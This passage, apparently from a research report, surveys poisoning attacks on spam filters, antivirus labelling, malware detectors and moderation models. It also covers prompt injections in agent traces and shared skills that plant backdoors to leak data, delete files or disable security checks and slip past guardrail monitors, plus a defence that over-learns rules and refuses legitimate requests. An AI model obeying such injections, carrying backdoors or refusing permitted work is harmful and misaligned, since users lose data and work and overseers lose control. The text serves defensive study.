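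Another attack targets a single legitimate email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid is likely to use, including the names of the company and its products. In a test with 300 attack emails added to an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets, though this was only 12 of 20 emails.

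Every label in these experiments was correct, so independent labels would not have helped. A reviewer who checked each attack email would have agreed that it was spam. Nelson and colleagues' main defence was to measure each message's effect on the filter before training on it.

Gmail users can supply false labels directly by reporting spam as "not spam". Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that Google regularly saw advanced spammer groups do this with huge amounts of spam, including at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any of them shifted the filter, so this is good evidence that attackers try to poison a working system, but not of how often they succeed. He recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, but notes that limits on accounts and internet addresses have helped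 create a black market in both.

### Labels copied between antivirus products

Antivirus companies also learn from each other's verdicts. The website VirusTotal runs uploaded files through many companies' scanners and shares the results with those companies. If several competitors call a file malicious, an overloaded analyst can choose to examine it first. But a company that adopts their verdict without examining the file will repeat any mistake they made.

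The antivirus company Kaspersky, its Russian competitor Dr.Web and a magazine each tested this with clean files, and later accounts have confused their experiments. *On the way to better testing*, an article on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes the magazine's test and Kaspersky's own. The details of Dr.Web's test come from an interview that its chief executive, Boris Sharov, gave to KrebsOnSecurity (2015).

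| Who ran the test | Clean files | False label planted | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A German computer magazine (results presented in October 2009) | 1 | Kaspersky flagged the file at the magazine's request | More than 20 scanners flagged it some months later |
| Kaspersky (shown to journalists in January 2010) | 20 | Kaspersky flagged 10 of them | Up to 14 other companies flagged those files within ten days |
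| Dr.Web (2012 or earlier) | 2 | None | Seven products flagged the files at first, and half of the products did a week later |

KrebsOnSecurity, summarising a Reuters article, attributes ten files to the magazine, but those files were part of Kaspersky's test. Sharov said that Dr.Web "did the same kind of thing", but Dr.Web never flagged its files and told the testing laboratories that they were clean. The false detections that spread in its test therefore came from some other source. The figures come from Sharov's memory of events several years earlier.

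Kaspersky's test was better designed because the ten files it did not flag could serve as a comparison, but Securelist gives no result for them. The figure of 14 is also a maximum. ESET's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) points out that several companies flagged only one or two of the files, and that at least one product only called them suspicious. Kaspersky accepted that some detections probably came from other companies' own overcautious rules.

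An accident soon afterwards left clearer evidence of copying. In March 2010, the antivirus company Panda Security released a harmless file that customers could use to test their connection to its servers. According to Panda Security's *Automated false positives*, Kaspersky's scanner began flagging the file on 20 March as Bredolab, an unrelated kind of malware. By mid-May, 22 more scanners had flagged it, 14 of them under the name Bredolab. Several scanners might independently mistake a clean file for malware, but they would be unlikely to choose the same wrong name. Some of the 22 came from the same companies, so they represent fewer than 22 separate decisions. Kaspersky, which had complained that others copied its labels, was the source of this error and withdrew the detection by early June.

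Copying makes agreement between scanners much weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose ten scanners each wrongly flag 1% of clean files. If their errors are independent, all ten will wrongly flag about one clean file in 10²⁰, but if nine of them copy the tenth, all ten will wrongly flag one in 100.

Antivirus companies had a reason to copy a competitor's detection even when they suspected it was wrong. Magazines ranked products on collections of up to a million files, far more than testers could examine, so the testers labelled many files by running other scanners on them. A product that correctly passed a clean file could lose points if competing products had flagged that file. Kaspersky blamed this kind of test for the copying. ESET thought any test would have the same problem unless someone checked the files. The two companies' later joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*,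 called for tests with fewer, properly checked files.

A false label can also affect files that nobody planted. ESET reports that a journalist found at least two products flagging a trivial "hello world" program built with the same software and settings as Kaspersky's test files. ESET suspected that those products had learned to treat traces of the build software as a sign of malware. If so, Kaspersky's ten harmless files had caused false detections of other harmless programs.

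### An attack on Microsoft, and an accusation

Attackers have since done this deliberately. Jia and Batchelder, of Microsoft, describe an incident in which someone fed the company's automated systems hundreds of clean files containing fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other companies used to recognise malware. This happened on 6 March 2013. In response, the systems issued three false detections the next day, which flagged clean files as malicious and affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft corrected the detections within eight hours.

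In the slides for the same talk, Batchelder and Jia (2013) add that the attackers targeted other companies and exposed weaknesses in how the industry exchanges samples. The Microsoft case is stronger evidence than the Gmail case because Microsoft traced the harm its customers suffered to the planted files. The attackers needed only a way to get files into the stream that Microsoft's systems processed automatically, not access to the systems themselves.

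In August 2015, Reuters reported allegations by anonymous former Kaspersky employees that the company had secretly tried to make competitors' products, including those of Microsoft, AVG and Avast, flag legitimate files as malware. They said Kaspersky had assigned staff to work out how rival products detected malware, and had sent doctored files to VirusTotal to cause the false detections.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said that its only experiment was the public one with 20 harmless files, and that it had been a victim itself. In its reply to Reuters, it described an attack in November 2012 that led it to misclassify files from the Chinese internet company Tencent, the Russian company Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. Antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks, and Kaspersky said in 2015 that it was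 still unclear who was behind them. Sharov, a competitor, was not convinced by the allegation and argued that such files could fool only companies that did not analyse files themselves.

### Malware detectors trained on other machines' labels

Many newer malware detectors learn from large collections of labelled programs, and the labels often come from antivirus products. Three studies in 2026 tested what an attacker could do with such a system.

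In the study by Dolejš and colleagues, published in May, the attacker knows roughly which features of a program the defender measures, but has no access to the defender's model or private data. The attacker alters working malware to look more like harmless software and tests it on a substitute model trained on public data. The defender then collects the altered files with other new samples and retrains its model.

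The detector's recall fell from 94.7% to 86.0% when altered files labelled "benign" made up 2.85% of the training data, but its performance stayed stable when those files were labelled correctly. The researchers assigned the labels themselves, so the result shows the effect of such errors but not how often an attacker could cause them.

The damage may also be easier to repair than the fall in recall suggests. The detector's AUC stayed at 0.992, so it still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost as well as before. But the threshold for flagging a file had risen from 0.60 to 0.79, and the false positive rate had dropped from 3.2% to 0.9%. Lowering the threshold would probably recover much of the lost recall, though the defender would need some correctly labelled files to notice the problem.

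Dolejš and colleagues tested a filter made of three models, each trained on different features of a separate set of files. A new file entered the training data only if all three agreed on its label. The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered files and kept 84.5% of clean data. But the heavily altered files had reduced the detector's recall by less than two percentage points, while the lightly altered ones caused the large drop. The researchers say the filter readily detects the lightly altered files too, but they give the 95.6% figure only for the heavy alterations. They also tested only one round of retraining, whereas a real attacker could keep sending files.

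In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, another paper from the same university, Košťál and Jureček (2026) show more clearly how much the labels matter. They imagined a second classifier that labels the altered malware, and varied the share it got wrong. When altered files made up 0.5% of the training data and were all labelled "benign", the share of altered malware that escaped detection rose from 26.1% to 92.8%, while the F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 0.996. Adding altered files generally made the detector better at catching such malware when no more than 10% of them were mislabelled, but made it worse when 20% or more were.

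The same files can therefore be useful training data or poison, depending on who labels them. The exact threshold is unlikely to hold elsewhere. Košťál and Jureček suspect that their first dataset contained too many similar files. On a more varied dataset, the detector missed 72.9% of altered malware before any poisoning.

Both papers assume the wrong labels, but *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) shows how an attacker could obtain them. Antivirus products often rely on short, exact patterns in a file, while learned detectors use broad features of the whole program. A tiny change can therefore reverse the antivirus verdict while leaving the features the detector uses almost the same. A detector trained on the altered file then learns to mislabel the original program too. The attacker only needs to submit files to a public scanning service and read the results,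 and needs no knowledge of the detector that will later use them.

The researchers used 13 antivirus products to label the files and trained eight kinds of detector on about 241,000 programs. They chose 60 targets, half of them malicious and half harmless, and added up to 100 altered copies of each to the training data. The detectors then misclassified 92% of the original targets on average, compared with 56% when only five copies of each were added.

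Yang and colleagues emphasise that the poisoned copies for each target made up 0.06% of the training data. But the copies for all 60 targets together made up 3.7%, which a defender would be more likely to notice. Tests with one target at a time suggest that 0.06% can be enough. All eight detectors learned to pass the WannaCry ransomware as harmless, and all eight learned to flag a component of Kaspersky's own antivirus software.

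Ordinary testing would not have exposed the attack, because the average F1 score on clean files only fell from 97.43% before poisoning to 97.37% after. Six published defences, most of which look for unusual training examples, left between 82% and 87% of the targets misclassified. The altered files are hard to find this way because they resemble normal programs and only their labels are wrong. They also closely resemble each other, so Yang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, limiting how many near-copies of one program can enter the training data.

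Yang and colleagues also submitted 30 altered harmless files and 30 altered malicious files to VirusTotal, which uses more than 70 scanners. The harmless files went from no detections to an average of 25.9, well above the threshold of about ten at which many dataset builders label a file malicious. The malicious files fell from an average of 52.4 detections to 29.4, so dataset builders would still have labelled them correctly. The attack can therefore make harmless software look malicious on a real service, but the researchers have not shown that it can make malware look harmless there. They also did not poison any company's real training data. Their results assume that the defender collects the attacker's files and trusts the labels.

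### Mass reporting

On a social platform, attackers can make a harmless post look harmful without altering it. Many accounts can report the post, or everything one person writes, in the hope that the platform will remove it. Bursztein calls such tactics feedback weaponization, and says attackers use them to hurt competitors, take revenge and cover their tracks. In 2017, for example, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down the news channel CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein also shows a black-market discussion of how to use Google against a competitor.

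False-reporting campaigns aim to get something penalised, and they can succeed without changing any model. If a platform automatically hides posts after a certain number of reports, enough false reports will trigger the rule. Bursztein classes the tactic as data poisoning, but his examples do not show that a model learned anything false from it. For a model to do so, the platform would also have to store the removal as a rule violation, fail to reverse it and train on the record.

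If that did happen, a small campaign could have a large effect on one subject. Suppose 60 posts in a training set of a million mention a small protest group, and all 60 are harmless. If false reports get 40 of them removed, only 0.004% of the labels are wrong. But two-thirds of the posts that mention the group are now labeled as violations, and a model may learn to treat its name as a warning sign. The experiment in which dishonest votes taught a small chatbot falsehoods about an invented animal makes this plausible, though it did not involve moderation.

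Bursztein advises platforms against tying penalties directly to reports. He recommends that they first assess whether the reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence. He adds that the person who seems to benefit from fake activity may be innocent, because attackers sometimes buy fake likes for someone else's post to get that person punished.

### Reviewers who mislead the model

Some platforms have a language model make a first judgment, then show it a human reviewer's feedback and ask it to decide again. The feedback can correct the model, but a dishonest reviewer, or someone using a reviewer's account, can also use it to mislead the model. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, using two collections of English-language posts, one on social bias (SBIC) and one on implicit hate (IHC).

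Each model first labelled a post "hateful" or "normal". It then received an invented message saying that a trained human annotator had reviewed the post and chosen a label. The simplest messages gave only the label. Others added a reason specific to the post, a stricter or looser rule for what counts as hate speech, or both. The researchers also ran the test with messages that supported the correct label.

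On average, wrong messages lowered the accuracy of two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B, by 26.49 percentage points, and correct messages raised it by 14.77 points. These averages cover both collections and all four versions of the message. The table shows accuracy for the version with both a rule and a reason.

| Model and posts | No message | Wrong message | Correct message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
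| Qwen3-8B, SBIC | 75.9% | 22.3% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, IHC | 64.7% | 29.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B, SBIC | 78.3% | 45.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemma4-E4B, IHC | 71.7% | 42.5% | 86.3% |

Correct messages had a larger proportional effect than wrong ones, although the two averages suggest the opposite. The models were initially right about 73% of the time, so correct messages had less room to help. Wrong messages turned roughly 36% of the models' correct answers into errors (26.49/72.6), while correct messages fixed about 54% of their errors (14.77/27.4). Perhaps the models were less certain about the posts they had misjudged. A platform that used such feedback would still gain from it only if most of it was honest.

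Larger commercial models were vulnerable too. On the SBIC posts, the version with a rule and a reason reduced GPT-5.1's accuracy from 83.9% to 63.4%, and Claude-4.5's from 85.6% to 37.6%. It was easier to make most models label a normal post hateful than to make them label a hateful post normal, but Llama-3.1-8B was the opposite. An attacker who wants a harmless post removed may therefore succeed on one platform and fail on another.

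The experiment changed the models' decisions without retraining them, but such changes could still affect training if a platform stored the revised verdicts as labels. The case file would then show a human reviewer and a model in agreement, although both verdicts came from one dishonest message. The model's verdict would no longer be an independent second opinion because it had moved towards a person's, just as people moved towards a machine's suggestion in the anchoring experiments. A platform could preserve some of the evidence by storing the verdict the model gave before it saw any feedback.

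Lu and colleagues tried several defences. Telling the model to ignore the annotator's opinion raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the SBIC posts from 22.3% to 44.3%, still far below the original 75.9%, and hardly helped Gemma4-E4B. Showing the models a correct opinion before the wrong one made them call almost everything hateful, so they got nearly all the hateful posts right and most of the normal ones wrong. This was the main reason the second defence appeared to work better.

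Fine-tuning on examples of such exchanges was much more effective. The wrong message then lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the SBIC posts only from 87.6% to 84.6%. But Lu and colleagues report the fine-tuned models' results only with wrong messages, so the models may have learned to ignore reviewers, including those who are right.

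## Attacks that pass through the agent's own traces

An attacker can poison training data without writing any of the records. Anyone who can change what an agent reads while it works may be able to change what the agent does, what its trace contains and what the next model learns from it.

Suppose a company sends an agent to compare prices on suppliers' websites and saves the traces as training examples. One page contains a hidden instruction to send the customer's details to an outside server. The agent obeys, then finds the right price. The trace shows a trusted agent completing its task, so the company keeps it. A model trained on many such traces will learn to find prices, but it may also learn to leak customers' details when it reads a similar page.

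Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. An ordinary injection affects only the sessions in which an agent reads it, and it stops working when someone removes the page. Once traces of those sessions become training examples, the injected behaviour is in the weights of a new model, and removing the page no longer gets rid of it. The new model may also serve many more people than the agent that visited the page.

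*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called environment poisoning. A developer has a strong "teacher" model collect traces and fine-tunes a cheaper "student" on them, which costs less than paying people for demonstrations. The attacker adds an instruction to a page the teacher reads, along with a trigger, which is some harmless-looking text that the attacker can plant again later. The teacher follows the instruction, and fine-tuning makes the student more likely to take the same action when it reads something similar. If the student comes to associate the action with the trigger, it has a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present.

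These attacks work only if the teacher obeys the injection. If it ignores the instruction and carries on with its task, the trace is a good example of how to behave. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) found that three recent models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, ignored the injections in their tests, although two other models did not. Boisvert and colleagues' web experiment used an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, as the teacher.

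### Three ways to plant a backdoor

Boisvert and colleagues, mainly from the software company ServiceNow and the Mila research institute in Montréal, compared environment poisoning with two more direct attacks. An attacker can give the developer poisoned traces, or publish a model that already has a backdoor and wait for developers to build on it. The team presented the work at the ACM CAIS conference in May 2026.

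The experiments used two standard benchmarks, τ-Bench and WebArena. τ-Bench simulates customer service for a shop or an airline, where the agent uses software tools to look up and change orders. WebArena tests agents on website tasks. In both, the attacker wanted the agent to send private information to an outside server. Environment poisoning placed the instruction in a tool's output on τ-Bench and in a hidden part of a web page on WebArena. The table shows how often the trained models carried out the attack when they encountered the trigger.

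| Attack | τ-Bench | WebArena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned traces supplied directly | 97% (100 poisoned examples, 2.5% of the data) | 99% (454 examples, 1%) |
| Backdoored model, then trained on clean data | Over 90% | 100% |
| Environment poisoning | 100% (200 examples, 5%) | 92% (1,242 examples, 2.3%) |

With directly supplied traces, the effect on τ-Bench appeared suddenly. Forty poisoned examples had no effect and 80 produced an attack rate of 1%, but 100 produced a rate of 97%. Larger models were no safer. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack worked 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and over 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

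In the environment-poisoning tests, the planted instruction was the trigger, so the student might have followed it even without the poisoned training, as in an ordinary prompt injection. To check, Boisvert and colleagues tested the student before fine-tuning. It followed the instruction 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena, compared with 100% and 92% after fine-tuning. The poisoned traces evidently made the student much more likely to follow that instruction. But the attacker still had to plant the whole instruction again, so these tests do not show that a harmless-looking trigger would have been enough.

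The baseline was also a student that had not been trained for the task. Some of the increase may come from learning to use the tools at all, especially on WebArena, where the untrained student completed only 0.6% of tasks. A student fine-tuned on clean traces would have been a better baseline.

Fine-tuning on the poisoned data also improved the student's performance on ordinary tasks. Task success rose from 22.6% to 43.8% on τ-Bench and from 0.6% to 16.3% on WebArena. The improvement came from the clean traces, which made up most of the data. On τ-Bench, the same model reached 41.7% when it trained on clean traces alone. A developer who tracked only task success would have seen a successful training run with or without the poison.

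### Why screening left enough poison

The poisoned web traces had to pass the pipeline's quality control. One model explored the websites, another inferred what goal its steps might serve, and a third scored how well the steps fitted that goal. Only high-scoring traces entered the dataset. These checks measure whether behaviour is sensible, and an agent that follows an instruction on a page can appear to be doing what the site requires.

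Boisvert and colleagues then ran four guardrail models, which are models trained to flag harmful content, over the data from the poisoned environments.

| Guardrail model | WebArena: poisoned examples flagged | WebArena: clean examples flagged | τ-Bench: poisoned examples flagged | τ-Bench: clean examples flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite Guardian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
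| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |

On WebArena, AprielGuard would remove most of the 1,242 poisoned examples but leave about 380. In the direct-poisoning runs, the smallest number of examples that had any effect was 225, and 454 gave an attack rate of 99%. The 380 would therefore probably have some effect, though it is hard to say how much. On τ-Bench, the best filter would leave 158 of 200, well above the 100 that had been enough before. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that the attack would survive screening, but they did not train a model on the filtered data, and the direct-poisoning runs used different triggers.

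The τ-Bench figure may also understate how well the filter would work in practice. A detection counted only if GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged the step containing the injection, but the model often flagged a customer's address or card number elsewhere in the trace. A developer who discarded every flagged trace would therefore remove some poisoned ones for the wrong reason. If the filter flagged half of all traces, poisoned or not, discarding them would leave about 100 poisoned traces and remove half of the clean data.

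Directly supplied traces were harder to detect because they contained an inconspicuous trigger and no injected instruction. No filter caught more than 8% of them. Environment poisoning leaves more evidence, at least when the developer keeps the full text the teacher read.

Checking the finished agent while it worked gave mixed results. With two guardrail models, the attack rate of directly poisoned agents stayed at 100% on τ-Bench and fell only to about 94% on WebArena. When OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judged the agent's actions, it caught every attack on WebArena with no false alarms, but on τ-Bench it caught none and wrongly flagged 89% of harmless cases. A shop's agent routinely handles names, addresses and card details, so a judge has to understand the customer's request to know whether sending that data somewhere is wrong.

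*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls effective defence against this kind of poisoning an open problem. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most defences target injection, while poisoning receives less attention. Injection defences still help here, because a teacher that refuses the injected instruction produces no poisoned trace.

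### Why clean training did not remove the backdoor

Boisvert and colleagues found that fine-tuning backdoored models on clean data did not remove the backdoor. On τ-Bench, they fine-tuned the models on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, mostly of general tool use, and the attack rate stayed above 90%. On WebArena, they used the original training data with all the poisoned examples removed, and the attack rate stayed at 100%.

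A likely reason is that clean examples never contain the trigger. Fine-tuning rewards the model for acting correctly on the examples it sees, which a backdoored model can do, and doesn't penalise what the model would do if the trigger appeared. Clean training may still disturb the backdoor by accident, since it changes the same weights.

Poisoned examples had made up 50% of the data on τ-Bench and 25% on WebArena, far more than an attacker would normally manage, so the backdoors may have been unusually hard to remove. In the main τ-Bench runs, the clean training also adjusted the weights in steps a tenth as large as those that had implanted the backdoor. A lighter method, which trains a small set of added weights, used steps of the original size but was no better at removing the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues did not repeat the test on models poisoned through their environment.

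They also used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, whereas developers often add reinforcement learning. They argue that rewards for completing tasks would not remove a backdoor, because the backdoored agent still completes them. Later evidence supports this. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text, 0.1% of which falsely described a link between a trigger and a harmful command. They then turned the models into agents in three stages of training on clean data. The attack rate for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on preferred answers and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

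Those figures count an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts ran the command, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. The trigger also occurred naturally in users' requests. When the attacker had to plant a rare string instead, the final rate was only 10.5%. The experiment shows that backdoors can survive reinforcement learning, but the poison was ordinary web text rather than agent traces, so it doesn't show that backdoors from environment poisoning would survive.

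Finding the backdoor in the weights was no easier. Boisvert and colleagues tried a method that learns what normal activity inside the model looks like and flags departures from it. The method flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and all harmless tasks on WebArena. A developer who discovers poisoned traces may therefore have to retrain from a clean checkpoint.

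### Turning traces into shared skills

Traces can also influence later agents through skills instead of weights. In some systems, a language model called an evolver reads a batch of traces and writes the useful patterns it finds into a skill, which may guide the agents of many users.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, tested in August 2026 whether someone who contributes a few traces can get a harmful instruction into such a skill. Their attacker can read the current skill and submit traces, but cannot edit the skill or see other people's traces. This gives the attacker more control than environment poisoning does, because the attacker writes the poisoned traces directly. The attack has to pass three stages:

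1. Inclusion: the traces get through any filters and reach the evolver.
2. Attribution: the evolver decides that the planted behaviour helped the task succeed, or that its absence caused a failure.
3. Realization: the behaviour survives summarising and merging, and appears in the finished skill.

An ordinary injection only needs the agent to follow it, but this attack needs the evolver to identify the behaviour as a lesson worth teaching. Chen and colleagues therefore took traces of real spreadsheet tasks and added a step that seemed to overcome an obstacle just before the task succeeded. This worked in all 25 trials. Mentioning the behaviour at one point without linking it to the outcome worked in 8 of 25, and scattering it in fragments across traces worked in 11 of 25.

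The attacks targeted SkillClaw, which pools sessions from many users, and Trace2Skill, which has separate language models analyse successes and failures and then merges the lessons. Each batch held 30 traces, three of them poisoned. The table shows the number of trials in which the harmful instruction ended up in the skill.

| Planted instruction | SkillClaw | Trace2Skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send out confidential data | 137 of 150 | 101 of 150 |
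| Delete source files | 139 of 150 | 124 of 150 |
| Install software from the attacker's source | 124 of 150 | 116 of 150 |
| Switch off security checks | 146 of 150 | 28 of 150 |
| Total | 546 of 600 (91%) | 369 of 600 (61.5%) |

The last kind of instruction was the most successful in SkillClaw and the least successful in Trace2Skill. In Trace2Skill, the poisoned traces were failures and the analysing model had to work out what was missing, but switching off a security check is not a convincing repair for a failed spreadsheet task. In SkillClaw, the same step could pass as part of a normal workflow. A filter tuned to the instructions that succeed in one system could therefore miss those that succeed in another. Results also varied with the choice of evolver. In SkillClaw, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the instruction into the skill in 70 of 100 trials, while two other models did so in all 100.

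### Why repetition looks like experience

When one trace in a batch of 30 was poisoned, the instruction reached the skill in only 5 of 25 trials. With two poisoned traces, it reached the skill in 21 trials, and with three, in all 25.

Repetition is a sensible way for an evolver to separate useful habits from accidents. Suppose an odd but irrelevant step turns up by chance in 1% of honest traces. A batch of 30 traces has a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of containing it at least once, but only about a 4% chance of containing it at least twice. An evolver that ignores steps it has seen only once will therefore discard most accidents and keep most real habits.

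This reasoning assumes that the traces are independent. One person can make a planted step look like a habit by submitting two traces that contain it, which takes only one extra record. Antivirus companies faced a similar problem when several scanners gave the same result only because they had copied one another. An evolver could require support from several unrelated users, as Chen and colleagues did in a small pilot, though someone with many accounts might fake that support.

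Adding honest traces to the batch did little to stop the attack. Three poisoned traces still succeeded in 22 of 25 trials when the batch grew to 100 traces. A single poisoned trace in a batch of that size failed in all five trials. As with the dishonest votes on chatbot answers, the number of malicious records seems to matter more than their share.

### From skill text to behaviour

Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the harmful instruction appeared as new text in the skill. The instructions referred to harmless placeholders, and nobody ran them. The trials covered a single cycle of learning. In SkillClaw, the researchers switched off two optional checks, one on session quality and one on new skills before publication. These checks do not examine who supplied the evidence, as the researchers note, but a model reviewing a spreadsheet skill might object to an instruction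 to delete the source files. The 91% is therefore best read as the success rate against SkillClaw's core process without those checks.

An instruction in a skill may also have no effect on what agents do. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, divide a successful attack into four steps: the evolver writes the rule into a skill, the agent loads that skill, the agent follows the rule, and following it has the intended effect. They let a language model repeatedly revise a set of poisoned tasks, judging each version only by whether the attack worked. The attack succeeded 28.8% of the time on average, and in three of eight set-ups it never did. In one of those three, the rule reliably reached the skill in a later round, but the attack still never succeeded. Telling the attacking model which step had failed made the attack substantially stronger.

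*Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, August 2026) describes another attack, which was tested on behaviour from the start. The attacker can only send the agent requests, like any other user. These requests lead the agent to take an extra action under a certain condition and to write down the rule it is following, so the agent's own trace contains both the rule and an example of it. The attacker repeats this across different tasks so that the rule looks generally useful.

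Luo and colleagues tested the resulting skills on new tasks that did not mention the rule. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the task correctly and also performed the extra action. With their default model, attacks succeeded in 45.6% of triggered tasks in a system called SkillOpt and 51.1% in Trace2Skill. With GPT-5.5, the success rate was about 70% in both, perhaps because a model that is better at finding patterns in traces is also better at finding planted ones. Writing the rule directly into a skill, which this attacker cannot do, succeeded 51.7% of the time with the default model.

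| | Chen and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the attacker supplies | Altered traces | Requests to the agent |
| Poisoned share in the main test | 3 of 30 traces | 20 of 40 traces |
| What counts as success | Harmful instruction in the skill | Extra action on a new task, with the task done correctly |
| Success rate | 91% and 61.5% | 45.6% and 51.1% |

Luo and colleagues' attack had to meet a stricter test with less access, so its lower success rates do not mean it was weaker, though it did use much more poisoned data. In SkillOpt, the average success rate was 39.4% with 5 of 40 traces poisoned, 51.7% with 20, and 37.8% with all 40. It fell when every trace was poisoned, probably because none were left to show the evolver when to leave the action out. The extra actions were harmless, such as adding a line to an answer or writing a code in a spreadsheet cell. A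 model might be less likely to learn or carry out a plainly dangerous action.

### Skills that produce their own evidence

Chen and colleagues suggest that a poisoned skill could generate evidence for itself. Agents that load the skill follow the planted instruction, so their traces show the same behaviour. Suppose agents load the skill for half of their tasks and always follow it. In the next batch of 30 traces, 15 would contain the behaviour, up from three, and all 15 could come from honest users. A rule that requires support from several unrelated users would now approve it. Chen and colleagues did not test this because their experiments stopped after one cycle.

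The closest test so far involves agents that write small programs for later use, using existing ones as examples. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted eight malicious programs in a shared library, each designed so that agents would copy its harmful part into new programs. They removed the planted programs after the first round and let the agents continue for five more rounds. The infection persisted with three of the six language models. By the end, agents using Qwen3-Coder-Next were adding a new infected program on 68% of tasks.

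Whether the infection lasted depended on how often an agent came across an infected program and how often it copied one it had seen. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the most at first. It saw a planted program on 78% of tasks and copied it in 53% of those cases, an infection rate of about 42%. But its own programs were so specific to each task that later searches did not find them, and the infection died out once the originals were gone. Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote more general programs, which kept turning up on unrelated tasks. These agents copied code instead of drawing lessons from traces, so the experiment makes Chen and colleagues' suggestion more plausible but does not confirm it.

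A backdoor in a skill can also last without more poisoned traces. After their attack, Luo and colleagues updated the skill up to five times with clean traces, and the attack's success rate stayed between 42% and 47%. As with clean fine-tuning, the backdoor rule probably survived because its trigger never appeared in the new traces, so nothing in them led the evolver to remove it.

Deleting the poisoned traces may not help either. In *SkillJack* (2026), Ying, Wu and colleagues found that 8 of 10 attacks still worked after they deleted the traces, because the skills made from those traces remained. A language model flagged 98.5% of the poisoned traces as malicious but only 11.4% of the skills. The 65 traces produced 264 skills, and some of the drop may be because not every skill contained the harmful step. Still, a company that screens only the skills could miss attacks that were obvious in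 the traces.

### True records, wrong lessons

An attacker may not need to falsify anything. In *SkillPoison* (2026), the attacker can only choose among real, verified successes and attach notes to them. The attacker aims to produce a skill that applies a sound practice in the wrong situations. For example, deleting a file after uploading it is reasonable if a backup exists, but a skill that omits this condition will eventually lose someone's data. Checking each trace would not reveal the problem, because every trace is correct.

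Noor and Jiang found a similar weakness in a defence that learns from attacks. The defence identifies harmful episodes in an agent's traces and writes security rules to prevent them. They planted an instruction that made an agent add an outsider to a private channel in a simulated workplace. The defence correctly classified this as harmful, but it often wrote a rule against adding people in general. Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. Afterwards, it completed 18, and in a second set of runs, about half.

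One episode was enough, whereas Chen and colleagues usually needed at least two traces. A security system has good reason to learn from the first attack it sees, since waiting for a second could be harmful, but this also makes it easier to mislead. The new rules still blocked the original injection in all 60 attempts, and the agent did unrelated tasks as well as before, so the defence would have passed a test of security alone.

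The same thing happened without an attacker. The model that judged the traces sometimes labelled a legitimate but sensitive action as harmful, and the defence then wrote a rule against it. Once such a rule exists, the agent refuses similar requests, so its later traces contain fewer examples that could show that the rule is wrong.

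## Testing an agent on records it helped to make

Developers often start by testing a triage agent on cases it has already handled. In the example of 1,000 alerts a day, the only known attacks in the file are the 14 that the agent escalated, so its recall appears to be 100% when it is actually 70%.

The same file gives the right precision, 14%, if the analysts judged the 100 escalated alerts correctly. Recall also depends on the number of attacks among the 900 closed alerts, which nobody examined.

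The file also biases comparisons against new versions. One that escalated 100 alerts and caught all 20 attacks would score no better than the old version, because the file labels six of those attacks "benign". Another version might catch the six attacks that the old one missed but miss six that the old one caught. Its true recall is 70%, the same as the old version's, but on the file it scores 8/14, or 57%. Developers who choose by recorded recall will therefore tend to pick versions that miss the same attacks as the old one.

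No statistical method can recover the true recall from the escalated alerts alone. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this by comparing two possible worlds. The escalated alerts are identical in both, but every closed alert is harmless in one and an attack in the other. Someone who sees labels only for escalated alerts cannot tell which world they are in.

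Checking precision can still give false reassurance. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a language model that labelled job advertisements as remote or not. Its "remote" labels were almost always right, so a researcher who checked a sample of them would have stopped without learning how many remote jobs the model had missed.

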